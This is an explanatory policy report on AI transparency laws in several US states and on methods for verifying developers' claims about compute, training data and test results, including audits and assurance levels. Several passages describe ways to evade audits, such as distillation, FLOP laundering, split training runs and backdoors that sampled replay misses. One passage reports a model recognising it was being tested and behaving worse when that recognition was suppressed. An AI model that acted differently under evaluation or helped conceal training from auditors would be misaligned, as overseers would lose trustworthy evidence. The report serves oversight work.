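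| Other steps taken under the framework | Shows whether the developer reports keeping its own rules, not whether they are strict |

For example, one developer's card might state that its model stayed below the developer's "high" level for help with biological weapons, while another's states that its model reached "level 3" and has extra safeguards. The second model is not necessarily more dangerous, because its developer may have set a lower threshold. Plain facts would be easier to compare, such as that an outside laboratory tested the final version for three weeks with its safeguards switched off. The act requires only a summary of how much outsiders were involved, and it does not require developers to include training compute in the report.

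### What California keeps confidential

Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The state therefore gets information about these internal models that the hospital does not.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information, so the hospital might learn how many incidents the office reviewed but not whether its own supplier had one.

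Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, though a buyer would probably also want to know about a theft that had caused no injury. If a thief copied the weights of the hospital's model but had not yet used them to harm anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. The state would have to rely on the framework's description of how the developer guards its weights, even though the theft had shown that description to be inadequate.

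### Training data in California

Since 1 January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers many developers that SB 53 does not. It applies to systems released on or after 1 January 2022 and to substantial modifications of them.

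The law requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including where the data came from or who owned it, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contained personal information or copyrighted work. Developers can give the size of the datasets in general ranges. The hospital would ask these questions about patients' records, but the answers may not help it choose. Almost any large collection of web pages contains somebody's personal information, so both developers could truthfully say that their data did. The hospital would still need to know what each had done to remove that information, and the law covers this only in general terms.

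### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act closely follow California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. The legal publisher Mondaq compares the three states' laws.

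| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| People harmed in a catastrophic incident | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
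| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |

From 2027, the Illinois act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The statement gives identifying details and points of contact, so it will be of little use to buyers. Starting a year later, these developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The other two states do not require an outside audit. The act also requires a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, including a summary of the developer's risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

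The three laws require similar public documents, so a developer can probably use much of the same text for all of them. A hospital in Madrid or Manchester can read that text too, because the developer must post it on its website. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which would override stronger state laws.

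### Computing power used to automate AI development

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended in its report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to the non-profit newsroom CalMatters. The state would use this to learn how far a developer has handed the design of its next model to AI, which training compute does not show. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for critical incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. Its recommendations are not binding and need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

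The proposal stems from concern about recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that evidence of faster development at Anthropic, and less alarming evidence from OpenAI, had increased fears that companies were close to it. Customers could not detect it by trying a product, because it would happen inside the developer before there was a product to try.

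The figure would be hard to interpret without rules on what developers must count and report. An AI agent may use little computing power to design an experiment and then start a training run that uses thousands of times more. If one developer counts the training run and another counts only the agent, their figures will not be comparable. A total can also rise because the developer has bought more machines, so regulators would need to know what share of the developer's computing power it represents. Even a well-defined figure would be more useful to a regulator, which could ask what the systems are doing, than to a hospital choosing software for discharge letters.

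### How much developers make public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best measure of what the public can see. Wan and colleagues divide its 100 indicators among the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies. The average score in 2025 was 40.69, so companies disclosed, on average, about two-fifths of the information the index covers.

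The average was 37 in the first edition, in 2023, and 58 in 2024. Companies prepared reports for the 2024 edition and published some information for the first time, which helps explain the rise. Because the indicators were rewritten and the set of companies changed from year to year, these figures don't establish a steady decline in openness. They show that the gains of 2024 were fragile, and that training data and compute remained among the least disclosed subjects.

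IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and still sell models, which counts against the view that secrecy is unavoidable. It is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could disclose as much with little competitive harm, because IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and its methods are probably worth less to a rival than those of OpenAI or Google.

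European law may do little to raise scores on the index, which measures what developers disclose publicly. Developers give the compute figures and training details in the Model Documentation Form to authorities, and only on request. A developer could therefore complete the whole form and gain hardly any points. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but does not require them to.

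*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) finds "systemic opacity in key areas" and argues that greater transparency would help consumers make informed decisions. The main gaps it lists are in data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. Because Rishi Bommasani also worked on the index and was vice-chair of the group that wrote the EU code's transparency chapter, agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had written them.

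### The case for confidentiality

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their methods private. Suppose a developer runs 200 expensive experiments and finds that a particular mixture of textbooks, computer code and synthetic data makes a much better model. A rival that learns the mixture can copy it without paying for the 199 experiments that failed. If every developer had to publish its methods, each would have less reason to look for better ones.

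Security is another reason to keep some disclosures from the public. A precise account of how a developer guards its model weights would help a thief plan to steal them, and an early report of a weakness could reach attackers before the developer has fixed it. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports out of public records, saying that publishing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

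Privacy is a weaker objection to the existing laws, which require developers to describe their training data rather than publish it. Publishing the data could expose the people who appear in it, but a developer can disclose that it used medical forums without reproducing anyone's posts. Privacy matters more for employees who report dangerous practices, and California keeps their reports out of the public records as well.

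The usual response to these concerns is layered disclosure, which gives each recipient only as much detail as it needs. The EU handles training compute this way. California does so through redaction. A developer may remove details from its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full text for five years and describe what it removed and why. However, the developer initially decides what to remove, and can keep its explanation vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret.

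How much the EU's approach protects a developer can be worked out for compute. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone who knows two of these can estimate the third. The form's own examples include a model with 73 billion parameters and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. If they belonged to the same model, its training would have taken about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival that knew the exact compute and the exact number of parameters could recover the 15 trillion tokens, which the developer may regard as a secret.

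Rounded compute figures reveal much less than exact ones. Customers already learn from the form that this model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters. If they also learned its training compute to the nearest power of ten, they could conclude only that the developer used between about 5 trillion and 105 trillion tokens. That range is too wide to help a rival much, but the rounded figure would still give buyers a rough idea of the scale of the training. It is therefore reasonable to withhold exact compute from customers, but the case for withholding even a rounded figure is weak.

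Rounding is less useful for the facts that bear most directly on safety. The strength of a developer's defences against theft, for example, can't be rounded to the nearest power of ten. The developer can describe its defences in general terms, as California requires, but a careless developer can write much the same description as a careful one. Publishing the details would help thieves, so the hospital would need the judgement of someone who had seen them to tell the two developers apart.

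## Checking claims about compute, training data and test results

An auditor with access to a developer's confidential files still has to decide whether to believe them, because the developer can put a false figure in a private file as easily as on a website. The auditor can compare the figure with a record the developer doesn't control, such as an electricity bill, or require the developer to commit to a fixed version of its records before it knows which parts anyone will examine. Compute is the easiest claim to check, because a large training run occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks and someone has to pay for them.

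### Two estimates of training compute

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D training tokens, estimates compute from the design of the model. The 6 comes from the work done on each token. Predicting the token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

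6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some models use only part of themselves for each token, and for those the auditor counts only the active parameters.

The other estimate starts from the machines:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Utilisation, the share of that peak which training achieves, is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, in about 29 days.

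Suppose a developer says it trained the 70-billion-parameter model above on this cluster. The run should have taken about 18 days. A cloud company's invoice for 18 or 20 days supports the claim, while an invoice for 200 days would mean that the developer left a great deal out of its declaration. Honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance.

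The difficult cases lie between those two figures. An invoice for 36 days implies 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while the declared figure is below it. A twofold gap doesn't prove fraud, so the auditor would have to ask for utilisation logs and for the number format used in training, since chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and still be within that margin.

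Agreement between the two estimates means little if the developer supplied the inputs to both. A developer that halves both the token count and the chip-hours it reports will still produce matching estimates. Data from the cloud company are harder for the developer to falsify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each large customer's total compute twice a year, with supporting billing records, to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. This would work less well where the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group. A European regulator would have a further difficulty because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues.

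### What belongs in the count

Both formulas were easier to apply when nearly all of a model's training consisted of a single pass through text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the behavior that led to good answers. Most of the computing goes into the attempts. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Generating takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so generating the 100 answers takes 200 units of computing and training on the ten takes 60. An auditor who applied the 6 × N × D formula to the ten chosen answers would find less than a quarter of the total. The hardware formula counts all of it, if the developer used its own or rented chips and reported them.

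The European Commission gives almost the same example for synthetic data and requires developers to count all 100 answers. Its other rules are less intuitive.

| Activity | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded answers | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer then merges | Yes |
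| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, creates the largest gap between a model's compute count and what it can do. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent model that it never sells, then distil it into a product whose own count stays below 10²⁵. The product's count would include the compute used to generate the parent's private answers but not the compute used to train the parent. For merged models, Erben and colleagues suggested counting only the largest component model by default, though they admitted that this could let a developer hide compute in the others. The European Commission chose a stricter rule.

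A developer can report its compute honestly and still declare less than its chips performed, because chips sometimes repeat calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because they recalculated intermediate results instead of storing them. An auditor who sees the larger number has to find out whether the extra computation came from recalculation or from a second, undeclared run.

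Developers can also split a training run across cloud companies. If a developer divides 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among four of them, each sees 5 × 10²⁴ and has no reason to raise an alarm. Somebody has to add up the compute used in the four accounts, which requires the cloud companies to know who their customers are and to report each customer's usage to the same place.

### Accounting for every chip

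Compute accounting extends the hardware formula from one training run to everything a data centre does. The operator declares what its chips did over a period, and the auditor verifies the declared uses. They then compare the total compute for those uses with the maximum the chips could have performed in that period. A hidden training run could have used no more than the difference.

Over 90 days, the 10,000-chip cluster can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the auditor has verified uses totalling 2.5 × 10²⁵, only about 0.6 × 10²⁵ is left, too little for a hidden run above the EU threshold. But if the operator had secretly reached 50% utilisation, the capacity would be 3.9 × 10²⁵ and the remainder 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is enough. The conclusion therefore depends on knowing how efficiently the chips could have worked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and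 colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved research problem.

The method also doesn't cover chips the auditor doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, for which they would use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and staff interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated it could be ready within a year. That seems plausible for a cooperative company with ordinary billing records, but much less so for a government determined to cheat.

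### Replaying parts of the training

Compute accounting can show that a training run of a certain size took place, but it is harder to show that this run, on this data, produced the model on sale. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of training, made up of their code and settings, the order of the training data, and snapshots of the weights saved at regular intervals. The developer gives the auditor a hash of each item, a short string calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. This commits the developer to the transcript without revealing it, and a computing cluster that both sides trust can run the checks.

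Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out what those checks could be. The auditor loads one snapshot, repeats the next stretch of training on the data that the developer claims to have used, and sees whether the result is close to the next snapshot. Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, so the auditor does this for only a few stretches and uses a cheaper test on the others. A model predicts text that it has just trained on better than similar text that it hasn't seen. For a piece of text d and a snapshot W, Choi and colleagues measure

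M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. If M jumps between two snapshots, the developer probably did train on d in that stretch. The effect appeared in experiments on GPT-2 and on models of up to a billion parameters, and the checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run.

A developer might try to fake a training transcript. The crudest method is to present the finished weights as the random starting point and record a run that hardly changes them. A subtler method is to create data that pushes the weights towards the desired result. Choi and colleagues counter both by having the developer commit to the random starting point and the order of the data before training.

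An auditor who replays only a sample of training steps can still miss small changes. If the auditor replays each step with probability p and the developer cheated on k steps, the auditor misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, a developer that cheated on 500 steps has a 0.7% chance of going undetected, while one that cheated on a single step has a 99% chance. Sampling therefore works well for finding a large undeclared dataset but poorly for finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which can take only a few training examples to plant. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are not provably robust, and they assume that the auditor is allowed to see the data and the weights.

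Rounding makes replay less exact. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits, and different chips use different orders. An auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide something in them. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *OPEN-1B* by forcing every kind of chip to calculate in the same order. Anyone can replay a single step of their training run on ordinary hardware and get exactly the published result.

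Training the model so that the run could be replayed exactly was about five times as expensive as training it with well-optimised software. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and, judging by its throughput and training time, was trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the EU threshold. Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which published the training data and a snapshot for every 100 steps. Few commercial developers would publish that much, and even Gensyn says the software library that makes the replay exact is proprietary.

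Other researchers have reduced the computation needed by accepting less certainty. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a few updates chosen at random. This slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%, but the auditor has to trust disguised software on the developer's own machines and assume that the developer can't tamper with it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) is for customers who pay someone else to adapt a model, and uses sealed records of the training to pick out suspicious stretches to replay. This cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in tests where the trainer had used the wrong learning rate. When the trainer had skipped updates in a way that did not look suspicious, the method made the audit 38% slower.

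Cryptographers have a more ambitious aim, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, judges proofs of training substantially harder than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per training update for a model of 10 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than commercial models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this difficulty by proving the finished model's test performance instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. This takes 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could show the hospital that the model has a certain property, but not how the model acquired it.

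### Signed records and sealed tests

Chips could do some of the record-keeping. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its own activity, and anyone can check the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes signing how much work a chip did, which would support compute accounting, from the harder tasks of identifying the kind of work and checking what the dataset contained. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could combine these signed statements to prove that it did not, for example, train a model above a certain size.

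The receipts have to cover data as well as chips. A developer could do half of its training on unmonitored machines, bring the result into the monitored cluster as "external data", and get a receipt for only the other half. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this FLOP laundering and proposes logging the hash and size of everything that enters the cluster. The log would be small, roughly 30 megabytes for a million sources, but the chips that could store it securely are not yet in use.

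Secure enclaves apply the same idea to testing. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the developer loads its model and the auditor loads the test questions and code. The enclave runs the test, signs the result and publishes it in a register, where users can check that the model answering them is the one that passed. Neither side has to show the other what it loaded. This would meet one of developers' main objections to outside testing and keep the questions out of the next model's training data.

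| Method | What the developer commits to | What the auditor checks | What still rests on trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | A declared use for every chip | Whether verified uses fill the capacity | That there are no hidden chips and the utilisation is right | Billing checks are feasible now; checks that could withstand a hostile state are not |
| Proof of training | Hashes of code, data order and snapshots | A sample of replayed steps | That small changes did not slip through, and that the auditor keeps secrets | Prototypes, mostly at one or two billion parameters |
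| Hardware attestation | Records signed by the chips | Signatures and totals | The chip's maker and its resistance to tampering | Some security features are common; full monitoring is not available |
| Secure enclave | The model, before the test begins | The signed test result | The enclave's maker and the quality of the test | Research proposals |

Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest of their four assurance levels infeasible for now, mainly because of the gap between prototypes and commercial models. For the moment, an auditor of a frontier developer will rely mostly on invoices, logs and interviews. The auditor can catch careless false statements this way but might miss carefully prepared ones.

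### Proving that a work was left out

The hospital wants to know that nobody's medical file went into the model. Proving that data was left out of training is much harder than proving that it was included. To show that it trained on a licensed medical textbook, a developer can point to the stretch of training that contained the book, and the auditor can replay that stretch. But to show that it did not train on a particular file, the developer has to account for all of its training, because the file could be in any part it leaves out.

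*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an obvious way to hide training data. A developer first trains a model on data it scraped in private, then trains the same model on an approved dataset and presents only the second stage. Every step in the transcript is genuine, so the auditor must also verify that the run began from random weights and that the model was not changed between the last recorded step and its sale. Even with a complete transcript, the auditor can determine only whether an exact file was in the training data. If a patient's file is absent, the same details may still have entered through a copy on another website, a paraphrase, or synthetic text from an older model trained on the file.

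Liu and Sharma's system can check claims that particular data was included in or excluded from training if the developer opens its training data to the auditor. If only the weights are public, it can check fewer claims, such as that the test questions were not in the training data. It cannot certify anything about a model that the developer offers only as an online service, which is how the hospital would probably buy it.

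Outsiders without any records can try a membership inference test, which looks for signs that a finished model was trained on a particular text, usually by measuring whether the model predicts it unusually well. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research which found that such tests cannot reliably confirm or refute that a developer used a specific record, especially in very large models. A model may predict a sentence well because the sentence is ordinary or because many other pages quote it.

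Even a fairly good test would mislead if few of the suspected texts were in the training data. Suppose a test flags half of the files that a developer used and 5% of those that it didn't. A hospital checks 1,000 patient files, of which ten were in the training data. The test flags five of those ten and about 50 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of the flagged files were not in the training data. It also misses the other five files that the developer used. The memorisation check by Choi and colleagues resembles this test but is easier to rely on, because the auditor has a snapshot of the model from just after it was trained on the text, before the memorisation fades, and can average over many texts at once.

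### Whether the test results describe the product

A published test score can be accurate and still mislead if the developer chose it from many. Suppose a model's true score on a safety test is 70, and chance makes individual runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer runs the test 20 times and publishes the best result, it will report about 74 on average. An auditor can prevent this by having the developer register each test before running it and keep a log of every run.

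Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known recent case. Its Maverick model took second place on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that developers could download, which later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the tuning only in small print, and LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and an executive denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) later counted 27 private variants that Meta had tried on the site before the release.

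Buyers can sometimes detect a substituted model by sending the same questions many times to two endpoints, the online addresses at which software reaches a model, and comparing how often each answer appears. If one model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and another 50%, then 50 attempts on each will not distinguish them, but 400 on each probably will. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a more general test of this kind and applied it to companies that offer Meta's Llama models online. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the answers differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. A difference is not necessarily fraud, since a company may have compressed the model to save money. The buyer also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Meta's weights are public, but for a closed model the hospital could only compare this month's answers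 with last month's.

Developers openly declare some model substitutions. Donaghy and colleagues complain that developers can downgrade the model a paying customer receives, and they cite a 2026 help page in which Anthropic explains why Claude switched models during a conversation with its Fable 5 model. Even with that disclosure, a certificate for the first model would not cover the second.

None of these checks helps if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that the model sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in a hospital. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to go with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. The company still concluded that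 the model was better behaved than its predecessors. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internals to repeat that experiment. A secure enclave would not solve the problem, because it would only certify that the model had passed a test it could recognise.

### How much a verified compute figure is worth

Auditors can check claims about compute better than any others, but these claims are among the least informative about safety. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified limit on computing operations needs a separate analysis of whether it reduces the risk. Compute was always an indirect sign of what a model can do, and it has become a weaker one. Erben and colleagues give several reasons, including better training methods, synthetic data, and models that improve their answers by computing for longer after training. They still recommend using compute for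 one purpose, picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, because regulators can estimate it before a model exists.

A hospital has little use for that kind of sorting. Proof that both developers on its shortlist had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not help it choose between them. The differences that matter to the hospital are in how people at each company work, and an auditor has to visit each company to examine them.

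## Outside audits of a developer's safety practices

Outsiders who examine AI developers have mostly tested their models. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR query the finished model and a version without its usual guardrails, read the model's raw reasoning, and see updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. No hospital could get that much access, but the test covered only one model, and a hospital also needs to know who at the company can copy the weights and whether managers delay a release when their own rules require it.

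### How an accurate test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from an accurate finding about one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen.

The auditor may have examined only the developer's best-behaved system. A favorable report on the public chatbot can be accurate even if the auditor did not test an internal agent that can change the company's servers.

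Settings can change after an audit, just as they can after the hospital's own trial. If the developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many legitimate medical questions, the audit no longer describes the product the hospital uses. If the auditor tested a trial set-up that never matched the product on sale, the audit was inaccurate from the start.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to plan a fraud, yet write a polite letter from a bank, list a company's finance staff and design a payment page in three separate conversations, because each request looks harmless. Software that links these steps could carry out the whole fraud. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. The auditor therefore has to test the assembled system under realistic conditions.

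A developer's public product may be secure while the model's weights are not. An auditor who attacks only the public service could rate it highly and miss, for example, that a contractor's password gives access to the machines where the weights are stored.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to examine a developer's systems, computing hardware and governance together. Examining governance helps the auditor judge, among other things, how far to trust the other evidence. For example, an auditor will read a test report more sceptically after learning that its writers would lose a bonus if the release were delayed. However, a verdict on a whole company is harder to reproduce than a test score. There is no standard method yet for combining such varied findings into one judgement, and Brundage and colleagues list this as a subject for research.

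### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a buyer would be wrong to read "level 3" as a good safety grade.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
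| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the models' internals; samples of logs and training data; compute records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
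| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests, reads what the company provides and mostly accepts its statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit in some other professions.

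At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. She repeats a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the model she examined is the one customers receive, and compares release checklists with what staff say they did. She could then conclude that the company's test results can be reproduced and that it followed its own release procedure for this model. This is the lowest level at which the hospital would learn much about production conditions.

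An AAL-3 auditor monitors the company continuously and can examine any system or decision. She might confirm that the company declared every training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 auditors assume that the company will exploit any opportunity to cheat, and they depend on the signed hardware records that engineers are still developing. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, which requires far more assurance than a hospital needs.

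They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million, California's threshold for a large developer. For a company with revenue of $5 million, the cheapest audit would take at least 6%. Cost is therefore a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, but a strong one to requiring the same audit of every developer.

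In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Checking whether a developer keeps its promises

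A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how such a review could work. Their mock example starts with a developer that wants to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

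"Remain accurate" is too vague to check. Before the review, the company or a firm it hires therefore turns the aim into controls, which are specific actions that somebody either has or hasn't taken. The example has five:

- two named employees monitor the safety case;
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback;
- staff review the possible threats every quarter;
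- the team meets to discuss the safety case after each release.

The reviewer then asks for evidence. An organisation chart would identify the two employees, and minutes would show whether the quarterly reviews took place. To learn whether the incident procedure works, the reviewer could interview engineers or follow one case from the first alert to its resolution. System logs provide stronger evidence but are more sensitive. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer therefore has reason to make reviewers read the logs on its premises and to record which ones they open.

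Suppose the reviewer finds that the developer has four of the controls in place but held only two of the four quarterly reviews. The reviewer would find that the developer did not comply with that control, which is easy to establish by checking whether there are minutes for each review. Breaches are harder to find where the reviewer can check only a sample. If a developer made 60 release decisions in a year and broke its rules in three of them, a reviewer who examined ten at random would have a 57% chance of missing all three. Examining 30 would cut that chance to 12%.

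The company can then tell outsiders nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned fixes. A useful summary for the hospital might read, "The developer met four of the five controls we tested. It missed two quarterly threat reviews and has now scheduled them." In information security, companies usually advertise their certificate and show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. If AI developers did the same, the hospital's software supplier might see the report while the hospital saw only the announcement.

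Homewood and colleagues describe a minimal version that they think is feasible for a developer's first review. A large accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents, and grades the framework as it stands. The developer acknowledges that the review took place and doesn't delay any release because of it. The hospital would learn almost nothing from this version, but much more from their intermediate one. In that version, an accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm carry out the review together every year and interview staff. The developer publishes the overall result and holds back certain releases until it has corrected failures in a few key areas.

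Even a thorough compliance review does not assess whether a developer's rules are adequate, so a developer with lax rules may pass while one with strict rules fails. Homewood and colleagues leave that assessment to a separate "adequacy review". Vague rules are also easier to follow. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in Anthropic's framework saying that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before a final decision, which the company can't violate whether it asks or not. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer optional commitments to binding ones.

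Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may stay silent because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, auditors will learn less from interviewing them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

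### The industry's narrower view

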